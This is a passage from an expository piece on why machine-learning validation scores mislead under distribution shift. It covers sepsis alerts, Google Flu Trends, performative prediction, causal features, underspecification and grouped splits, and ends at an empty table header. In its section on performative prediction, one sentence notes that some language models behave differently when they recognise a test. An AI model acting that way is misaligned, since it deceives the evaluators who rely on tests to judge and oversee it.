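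Clinicians' own decisions may account for some of the model's accuracy. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record from which the model calculates its score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the timing of each prediction with the timing of the doctors' actions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding predictions made after clinicians had acted lowered it to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

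The correlation here depends on a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, but an alert is most useful before any doctor suspects it. The correlation can therefore fail in those cases even if nothing changes over time. This does not explain the whole gap between the developer's figures and 0.63, because studies also define sepsis differently.

*Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) describes a hypothetical early-warning system that relies on how often hospital staff order laboratory tests and check on patients. The system fails in a second hospital where staff have different habits, even though the patients' bodies work in the same way.

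### When the public changes its habits

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with official figures and kept those that fitted best. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) reports an average correlation of 0.97 between the estimates and the official figures across nine regions, on held-out data from after the training period.

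The service then badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that from August 2011 the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the official figure.

The link between these searches and flu depends on why people search. People look up flu symptoms because they are ill, because they have seen news about flu, or because the search engine suggested it. If the share of people searching for the last two reasons grows, the same number of searches corresponds to less flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt that media scares explain errors that lasted so long. They point instead to changes Google made, including recommending related searches and, from early 2012, showing possible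 diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms like "fever" and "cough". They could not determine how much each change contributed, since outsiders cannot rerun the search engine as it was.

"The Parable of Google Flu" also describes a weakness in how the search terms were first selected. The developers matched 50 million terms against only 1,152 data points, so some terms would fit well by chance or because they shared a season with flu. They had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example, which is played in winter. A term like that matches flu only because of the time of year, so an epidemic in spring is enough to break the link.

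### When the model changes what it predicts

Sometimes the circumstance changes because of the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *Performative Prediction* in the paper of that name. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once a model with settings θ is in use. Its average loss after release is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right].$$

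A model's settings determine both its predictions and, after release, the cases it is applied to. A validation score measures only the effect on predictions, because it uses cases from before the release.

Suppose an agency publishes a forecast θ of a price, and buyers react so that the average price becomes 10 + 0.5θ. Before any forecast, the average is 10, and held-out data confirm this. Publishing "10" moves the average to 15. The agency retrains and publishes "15", which moves the average to 17.5. The forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the average. If buyers reacted more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the error would grow each round.

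Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the distribution changes in response to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the squared error in the price example, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

A forecast can also make itself come true. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die soon, those patients may die sooner, and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and, after release, still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. A correlation that persists in use therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. Conversely,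 if doctors act on a warning and the patient recovers as a result, the record shows a false alarm.

Other people react because they want a particular output. Colombia used a household survey to calculate a poverty score, and households below a cutoff of 47 qualified for welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp jump in the number of households appeared exactly at the cutoff around the time that local officials received the formula. A score just under 47, previously a sign of poverty, could now also mean that an official had helped the household qualify. The system being tested may also react, as some language models behave differently when they recognise a test.

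### Whether causal knowledge can identify lasting correlations

In most of these cases, someone who knew why the correlation existed could have guessed what would break it. Many researchers therefore hope to use causal knowledge before release to select features whose relation to the label will last. They usually propose keeping only the features that cause the label, on the theory that causal mechanisms stay the same when other things change.

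Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability to determine when such a transfer is justified. One draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, then adds a square node with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. A set of features predicts the label in the same way in both populations if, given those features, no open path connects the square to the label. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), including Bareinboim, use this test.

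Using a variable as a feature normally blocks a path that passes through it. But if two arrows on the path point into the variable, the path starts out blocked, and using the variable opens it.

The portable scans show how this works. Suppose illness sends people to intensive care, and intensive care leads to portable scans:

$$\text{illness}\rightarrow\text{department}\rightarrow\text{mark}.$$

Buying mobile machines for the wards adds an arrow from the square to the mark. Two arrows now point into the mark, so a model that uses the mark alone opens a path from the square through the department to illness and fails the test. Adding the department as a feature blocks the path again, which agrees with the arithmetic above. A new admissions policy instead adds an arrow from the square to the department. Two arrows then point into the department, so using it as a feature opens a path. Under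 this policy, a model fails the test whether it uses the mark, the department or both.

Whether a shortcut still predicts the label in live use depends on how the target population differs from the training source, and the developers have not seen that population. Kostin and colleagues state that no amount of data from the training source can establish that a set of features will keep its relation to the label in the target population. Data from several sources can reveal features whose relation to the label has already varied, but a relation that was stable across all of them may still change in the next.

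Nastl and Hardt set out the further assumptions needed for keeping only the causes. The features must include every direct cause of the label, and the mechanism that produces the label must stay the same. The causal model then has the smallest possible worst-case error when the features can change by any amount, but a model with more features may do better under mild changes.

A simulation in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) makes the trade-off easy to calculate. The outcome is

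$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}+\text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** stands for the other features, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. If all the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared errors in live use are

$$\text{causal feature only: } 1+s^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{all features: } 1+(1-s)^2\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2.$$

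The causal model does better only if s is below one half. Machlanski and colleagues tested s = 1, where the model using all features did better, and s = −1, where the causal model did better. Discarding a non-causal feature therefore helps only if its relation to the outcome weakens by more than half. Similarly, a shortcut in the two-signal model did harm only once it became less reliable than the intended signal.

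Nastl and Hardt tested the causal proposal on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They split each dataset along a natural division. For example, they trained income models on data from other parts of the United States and tested them on New England. They used published research to pick out features that almost certainly influence the label, and a wider set that arguably do. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both on data like the training data and on the new population.

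Models with fewer features often start with lower accuracy, so the drop in accuracy between the two populations is a fairer test of stability. The causal models did no better on this test. Their drop was significantly larger than the drop for models with all features in seven tasks. It was significantly smaller in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Even adding consequences of the label to the causal features improved accuracy on the new population in all five tasks that had such features. Training methods meant to find stable relationships did not beat ordinary models that used the wider causal set.

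Some of the causal sets were very small, such as the strict set for hospital deaths, which had 5 of 7,491 features. In a task on sepsis, the wider set had 39 of 40 features, so it could hardly differ from using all of them. *When Shifts Happen*, a 2026 conference presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, reports accuracy on new populations for the same three groups of features. With boosted decision trees, accuracy was 69.9% for the strict set, 76.7% for the wider set and 77.0% for all features. With a simple neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. The strict set was clearly the least accurate, but the other two were close, and which of them was more accurate depended on the model.

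Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not that their results refute it. Two replies try to identify which assumptions failed. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps and found that many supposedly causal features had the least stable relation to the label. In the income data, these included place of birth and race. Many non-causal features hardly changed. The team suspects that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unrecorded causes interfered.

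This explains the result but does little to make the method practical. Nastl and Hardt had consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner, which is about what a careful developer could do. Machlanski and colleagues identified the unstable features by comparing both populations, which a developer cannot do before release.

The other reply is that hidden circumstances affect both the features and the label. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome rises with a feature inside every population, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. The populations differ in a hidden variable, and the model attributes that variable's effect to the feature. Methods that search for stable relationships made the same error. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable helped, which could explain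 why models with all features did well.

The portable scans suggest that this remedy works only while the extra feature stays linked to the hidden variable. The mark helps because it indicates the department, but it stops helping once the hospital buys new machines.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) introduces a model that predicts critical care outcomes using only causal variables. The study trained the model on patients aged 75 or under and tested it on older ones, and separately trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones. The model predicted well for the older patients, but a version that also used non-causal variables did better.

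Nastl and Hardt themselves name two cases, both described above, where causal methods might help: deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and the Boston hospital's change of record system. In each, people knew of a specific mechanism that would change. Vallée suggests that medicine could supply more knowledge of mechanisms, for example about the relation between blood pressure, flow and resistance, which physics constrains in every hospital. But Vallée presents this as a hypothesis with limited evidence, and considers a stable mechanism neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to transfer.

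Causal knowledge may be more useful for drawing up a shortlist. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression in which developers list the feature sets that might be stable, train a model on each, and use a small labelled sample from the target population to choose between them. With enough training data and limited change in the inputs, the choice is reliable if the best model's error is lower than the others' by at least roughly log(K)/n, for K candidates and n labelled target cases. If the differences are much smaller than that, no method can reliably pick the best model, even with unlimited training data. Large shifts tend to widen the differences between the candidates' errors, so developers need fewer labels to choose between them.

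## Whether the model with the higher score is the better choice for live use

Developers rarely have labelled cases from the target population when they choose between models, so they usually release the one with the highest validation score. This can work even if every score overestimates live performance, as long as the model that does best on held-out data also does best in live use. Whether it does depends on how far apart the scores are and on what changes after release.

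### Models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models whose scores tie. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on data from the training source. With F for the models the procedure can choose from and ε for a small margin, one can write this set as

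$$F^{*}=\{f\in F:\ \mathrm{err}_P(f)\le \min_{g\in F}\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Which model in F* the procedure returns matters when those models behave differently on distributions other than P. The procedure selects only by error under P, so arbitrary details of training determine which one it returns.

In the two-signal model, following the shortcut gave the best possible score, so every well-trained model would fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. With underspecification, there may be a model with the same score that would do well in live use, but developers get it only by luck. If someone repeats the training, a structural failure should recur in every run, while underspecification should produce models that perform differently on new data.

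One of the paper's examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is 2.9% for the first pair and 58% for the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data and changed only the starting guess for D, they got widely different forecasts.

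They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, their accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation greatly reduced every copy's accuracy, but the size of the drop depended on the seed. The copies with slightly higher held-out scores were not reliably better on the pixelated images.

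One experiment compared ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary one, but a statistical test suggested that its size did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly in calibration on the new one.

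Reliance on a shortcut can vary between runs too. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seeds. Every version's ratings had a correlation with human judgements between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also checked whether each version rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these preferences and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

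These experiments are dated, since ResNet-50 and BERT are tiny by current standards, but the paper includes one test of whether scale helps. Thirty copies of a larger image model, pretrained on a much larger dataset, again had held-out scores within a fraction of a point of each other. On low-contrast images, the standard deviation of their scores was 1.9 points, more than twice that of the ResNet-50 copies, but on pixelated images it was smaller than that of the ResNet-50 copies.

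### Choosing settings from a few informative cases

Developers also use validation scores to choose settings, such as how long to train. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method for handling unfamiliar data is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose these settings, because developers cannot use the unfamiliar data to do so.

Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), tested how well such choices work when data are scarce. For most of their tasks, they built training and validation sets in which a shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. They trained a model on each training set and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy.

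| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% |
| Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Hospital's colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% |
| Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Follicle size | 89.3% | 84.5% |

The first three drops are large because Delzer and Bender balanced those test sets so that the shortcut was right only half the time. The follicle data are real and keep their natural correlation. Their gap is 4.8 points, but each set had only about 150 images, so chance could explain it.

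The study then compared five methods for making such models rely less on the shortcut. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide for this purpose, because in the 98% sets a model that always follows the shortcut scores higher than one that ignores it and is right 95% of the time. For methods that use labels for the shortcut, Delzer and Bender therefore chose settings by average group accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracies in the four groups formed by the two labels and the two values of the shortcut.

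That measure gives the rare groups equal weight, but each rare group in the constructed validation sets had only two images, so a single image could move the score by 12.5 points. A model that is right 60% of the time in both rare groups has a 13% chance of getting all four rare images right. If developers try 20 settings that each produce such a model, and the models' errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one model will get all four right.

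Choosing settings by validation score sometimes gave poor results. One correction method removes the shortcut's direction from a chosen layer of the network. When the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, correcting the first layer scored best in validation on one version of the data, but correcting the sixth scored best on the test data. On the follicle data, the chosen setting reached an average group accuracy of 76.6% in testing, and changing one option would have raised it to 81.1%. A second method had to rely on automatically inferred labels for follicle size. With those labels, choosing a setting by validation score worked about as well as choosing one at random, and the chosen model reached 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected model.

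Selection worked on the squares, and the second method also chose well on the follicles when it had the true size labels. Delzer and Bender mainly blame the shortage of rare cases, which makes the score imprecise. More cases would help, but only for shortcuts that somebody has already identified and labelled.

### When a higher score does carry over

The candidates discussed so far had nearly equal scores or scores based on very few informative cases. The higher score seems to be a much better guide when models differ widely in quality. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on held-out data and on data from a shifted distribution. On many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

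| Training task | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | A re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Poses of computer-rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
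| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the model's size usually kept a model on the line relating validation scores to accuracy on shifted data. In these settings, developers who improved a validation score also improved accuracy on the shifted data.

The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts accuracies into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why it appears. The inputs for each of two labels form a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many inputs, the result is approximately

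$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation and acc is accuracy under each distribution.

Under the formula, every model can also get worse while the ranking stays the same. At α/γ = 0.7, the value Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, models with held-out accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% would have accuracies of about 82%, 88% and 95% on the shifted data. The order is unchanged, but the middle model's error rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. A high R² means that the points lie close to a line, but the validation scores would match accuracy on the shifted data only if that line were the line of equal accuracy. Developers who need 90% accuracy in live use could therefore correctly pick the best of ten candidates and still have a model that is not accurate enough.

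Shortcuts may not fully explain such a fall, because the new cases may also be harder. Miller and colleagues tested this with models that were trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, so there was no special reason to expect them to do better on the original CIFAR-10 test images than on the re-created ones. These models lost less accuracy on the re-created images than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. This suggests that the fall for the CIFAR-10 models came partly from fitting the original data and partly from harder images.

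A strong trend across thousands of models is also less helpful for choosing between two good ones. Suppose accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, and the line explains 98.4% of the variance, as it did for the satellite images. A model's accuracy would still typically differ from the line's prediction by about 1.9 points. If one model's higher score predicts a one-point lead over another on the shifted data, it would be ahead only about 65% of the time. Miller and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, whose models had almost identical scores.

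The trend also has outright exceptions. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy on slides of breast cancer tissue, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Random seeds don't fully explain this variation, because it remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. The strength of the trend also depends on the kind of shift. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the trend had an R² of 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images.

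The theory suggests why shortcuts might produce further exceptions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given model's weights, so a random shift doesn't affect any one model especially. Miller and colleagues point out that the linear trend can fail if someone uses knowledge of the models to choose the shift. A change in a shortcut isn't random in this sense either, even if nobody intends it, because it affects a feature that training has given weight to.

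### When a higher score goes with worse live accuracy

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the opposite trend on several datasets, where models with higher held-out accuracy did worse on shifted data. They used a more varied collection of models than earlier studies, which matters because comparing models that all rely on a shortcut to the same degree cannot show how much the shortcut reduces accuracy on shifted data.

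A small example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose the intended signal and the shortcut are both noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and each averages +1 for one label and −1 for the other. Either one alone gives 84.1% accuracy. A model adds w times the shortcut to the intended signal and outputs the sign of the total. In live use, the intended signal is unchanged but the shortcut's averages become +b and −b. If the measurements' errors are independent, the accuracies are

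$$\text{held-out: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),\qquad \text{live: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+bw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

| Weight on shortcut (w) | Held-out accuracy | Live, shortcut half as strong (b = 0.5) | Live, shortcut useless (b = 0) | Live, shortcut reversed (b = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

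Held-out accuracy rises as w goes from 0 to 1, but live accuracy rises only until w reaches b and then falls. If the shortcut keeps half its strength, the model with the second-best validation score is the best choice for live use. If the shortcut becomes useless or reverses, live accuracy falls with every gain in the validation score.

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied models that fit wrongly labelled training examples. To fit them, a model has to use irrelevant features that happen to distinguish them from the correctly labelled ones. These features may do little harm on held-out data but a great deal after a shift. The researchers found that higher accuracy on held-out data could then go with lower accuracy after the shift, and that more data did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

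### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut working

Many benchmarks show accuracy rising together on familiar and unfamiliar data, even though shortcuts can reverse this trend. One explanation is that shortcuts seldom do much harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025; also presented at ICLR 2026), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue instead that the benchmarks' shifts do not change the shortcuts in a harmful way, so a model that relies on them does no worse on the unfamiliar data.

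The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut. When they hold, scores before and after the shift no longer rise together. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. Compared with the training data, the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio.

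In the small example above, the model with w = 1 does worse than the model that ignores the shortcut only if b is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the shortcut's averages instead stay at +1 and −1 while its noise grows, its standard deviation must rise from 1 to more than √3, or about 1.73, before the model with w = 1 does worse. A benchmark with a milder shift would correctly rank the shortcut model higher for that shift.

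How well a model appears to handle unfamiliar data can depend heavily on the choice of test set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a benchmark with three sets of coloured digits, named +90%, +80% and −90% for the strength and direction of the relation between colour and label. Standard methods do well when tested on either positive set and badly when tested on the −90% set. Somebody who tested only on the +80% set would conclude that these methods cope with unfamiliar data.

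In most of the leading benchmarks that the 2025 paper audited, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data still rose together. The audit covered image datasets from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and a collection of online comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built DomainBed, found that ordinary training did as well as or better than methods designed for unfamiliar data on all seven of its datasets, a result that had disappointed researchers. The audit could explain this result, because a method that avoids the shortcuts in those datasets has no advantage if the shortcuts keep working. A similar explanation might apply to some of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, where models that used every feature did best on new populations.

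Whether such a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. It is a poor test of whether a model relies on a shortcut, because a model that relies heavily on one can still pass. But it may be a good guide to live accuracy if the shift resembles what the model will encounter after release. A benchmark chosen because the shortcut reverses will expose reliance on it, but won't show how likely a reversal is. The paper recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change correlations in ways that can really happen. That seems a sensible compromise, although a pandemic is not typical of the conditions in which models are used.

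### Failures hidden by the average

Even a shift that leaves most cases unaffected may change the shortcut for some of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases within existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted test cases each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of S cases on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. It gives each case a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

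$$\mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{held-out}},\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{selected}}\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The correlation is across models, after the probit transformation, and the second term keeps the subset close to the desired size.

| Task | Shifted cases | Correlation on all cases | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) |
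| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation was −0.83 for 50,000 of the chest X-rays (70%), but the other 30% made the overall correlation strongly positive.

Among 71,433 cases, there will be some that strong models got wrong and weak models got right purely by chance, and a search for such subsets will pick those cases out. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by dividing the models rather than the cases. They use 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between its results and the last 20% to calculate the correlations they report. Chance patterns in one group of models would not recur in another. The chest X-ray result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the final test used different types of neural network.

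Two comparisons help rule out simpler explanations for the reversal. Random subsets of a reasonable size kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the cases that most models got wrong mostly had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. The chest X-rays are a partial exception. Their 7,500 hardest cases had a correlation of −0.44, but the 7,500 that OODSelect chose had a correlation of −0.98. Subsets found in searches for different sizes also had more cases in common than chance would predict.

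These checks make it hard to dismiss the subsets as luck, but they don't establish that shortcuts are the cause. Anything that makes better models systematically wrong on certain cases would also pass these checks. Wrong labels could do this, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a mistaken label and be marked wrong. Better models might also call more scans normal, which would help on healthy patients and hurt on sick ones. The data make this second explanation less likely, since 39% of the selected scans had no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set. Label errors are harder to rule out, although they could hardly account for most of a dataset.

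A correlation also doesn't measure how much harm is done. If accuracy on a subset fell steadily from 80% for the weakest models to 79% for the strongest, the correlation would be close to −1, but a hospital would have little reason to prefer a weak model. Similarly, the strong positive correlations in *Accuracy on the Line* don't measure how far accuracy falls. The OODSelect preprint states that the positive trend "is often" an artifact of combining different kinds of cases, while the published abstract uses "can be", which fits the evidence better.

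Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, did not show the reversal when Salaudeen and colleagues used them without further training. Models that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate on the selected subsets, with correlations of 0.62 or more. The researchers do not take this as proof that such models avoid shortcuts. The models were not trained specifically on the original training data, so they had no particular reason to learn its shortcuts, and they may also have seen the public test images before.

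It is also unclear whether a developer could recognise similar patients in advance, because the search never held out any cases. OODSelect requires the true label of every case and the answers of hundreds of models. For the chest X-rays, the team compared the selected patients with the rest and found differences in sex, race and some diagnoses. For example, one category of lung-lining conditions applied to 68% of the selected scans and 61% of the full set. Without the labels, a hospital could not use a difference that small to identify the patients for whom the higher-scoring model is the worse choice.

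## Testing on sources and periods left out of training

Data collected from several sources, such as hospitals, or over several years may already contain some of the differences that a model will encounter after release. A random split puts cases from every hospital and year in both the training and validation sets, so a model can score well by relying on the peculiarities of each. Developers can remove that advantage by leaving out a whole hospital or year, training on the rest, and scoring the model on the part they left out.

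### What each kind of split tests

With K hospitals, developers can repeat this K times. They train a model f₋ₖ on every hospital except hospital k, measure its error rate on hospital k's cases, and average the results:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{k}(f_{-k}).$$

An external test uses labelled data from a source that supplied no training data. For example, each hospital in a dataset can be left out of training in turn and used for testing. The average error rate estimates how often a model trained this way would be wrong at a new hospital, provided that the new hospital differs from the others about as much as they differ from one another. The same procedure works for other groupings, and the score then estimates performance on a new group of that kind.

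| Left out of training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random cases | Performance on new cases from the same hospitals, people and years |
| A hospital | Performance at a hospital that supplied no training data |
| A person or a device | Performance for a new user or on a new model of phone |
| A dataset | Performance on material that somebody collected in a different way |
| The latest period | Performance on later cases from the same source |

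For a single task, the gap between a random split and a grouped one can vary widely with what is left out of training. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate people in a mine from a phone's readings of the magnetic field, which ore veins distort differently at each spot. With other settings matched, a random split overstated performance by 0.14 for an unfamiliar phone and 0.41 for an unfamiliar person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this overstatement came from leakage, because the models used 14-second stretches of a walk, and overlapping stretches could fall on both sides of a random split. The gap can therefore combine an error in the score with a real difference between sources.

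The team returned to one of the mines 34 months later and tested the unchanged models. Precision was at least 0.39, or 16.5 times the chance level, in 95% of the 299 repeated trainings. But the test used a newer phone, carried by someone who had supplied no training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

A time-based split can also create a difference between training and test data that live use would not have. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, because its dataset contained only finished trials, a split by starting date filled the test set with short trials. Longer trials from the same years were still running. Sorting the trials by completion date reduced the problem.

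A split by date does not test every kind of novelty either. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) finds that random splits overstate the performance of models that predict how long computing jobs will run, because the same users and applications appear in training and testing. A split by date would still leave many of the same users in both sets, so developers who expect new users need to leave out users as well as dates.

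### Why the number of groups limits the conclusion

Suppose that a model's true accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of τ, and that developers test m cases at each of K hospitals. If the average accuracy is a and the hospitals' results are independent, the standard error of the average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{a(1-a)}{Km}}.$$

If average accuracy is 80% and τ is 6 percentage points, testing on 1,000 cases from each of five hospitals gives a standard error of 2.7 points. With 10,000 cases from each, it is still 2.7 points, because extra cases shrink only the second term. Spreading the original 5,000 cases over 20 hospitals would reduce it to 1.5 points. The formula is only a guide, since models that share most of their training data don't give fully independent results.

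Even developers who knew the average accuracy exactly could mispredict accuracy at the next hospital. If accuracies follow a bell curve, about a third of hospitals would differ from the average by more than 6 points. The estimate of τ is also rough because it comes from only five hospitals.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) used 103,438 recordings of heart activity from only five sources, three of them Chinese. Random splits consistently overestimated performance on a new source. Leaving out whole sources gave estimates with almost no bias, but these varied more. Developers can get more results from random splits by dividing the data into more parts, but leaving out whole sources gives them only one result per source.

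The choice of test period can also change the result. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random and time-based splits for three models that predict clicks on advertisements. It measured AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With one starting date, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on the period just after training. With another, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. Anyone who had tried only the second date could have concluded that random splits do not inflate scores in this task.

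### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and kept each patient's images together when splitting the data. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

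| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
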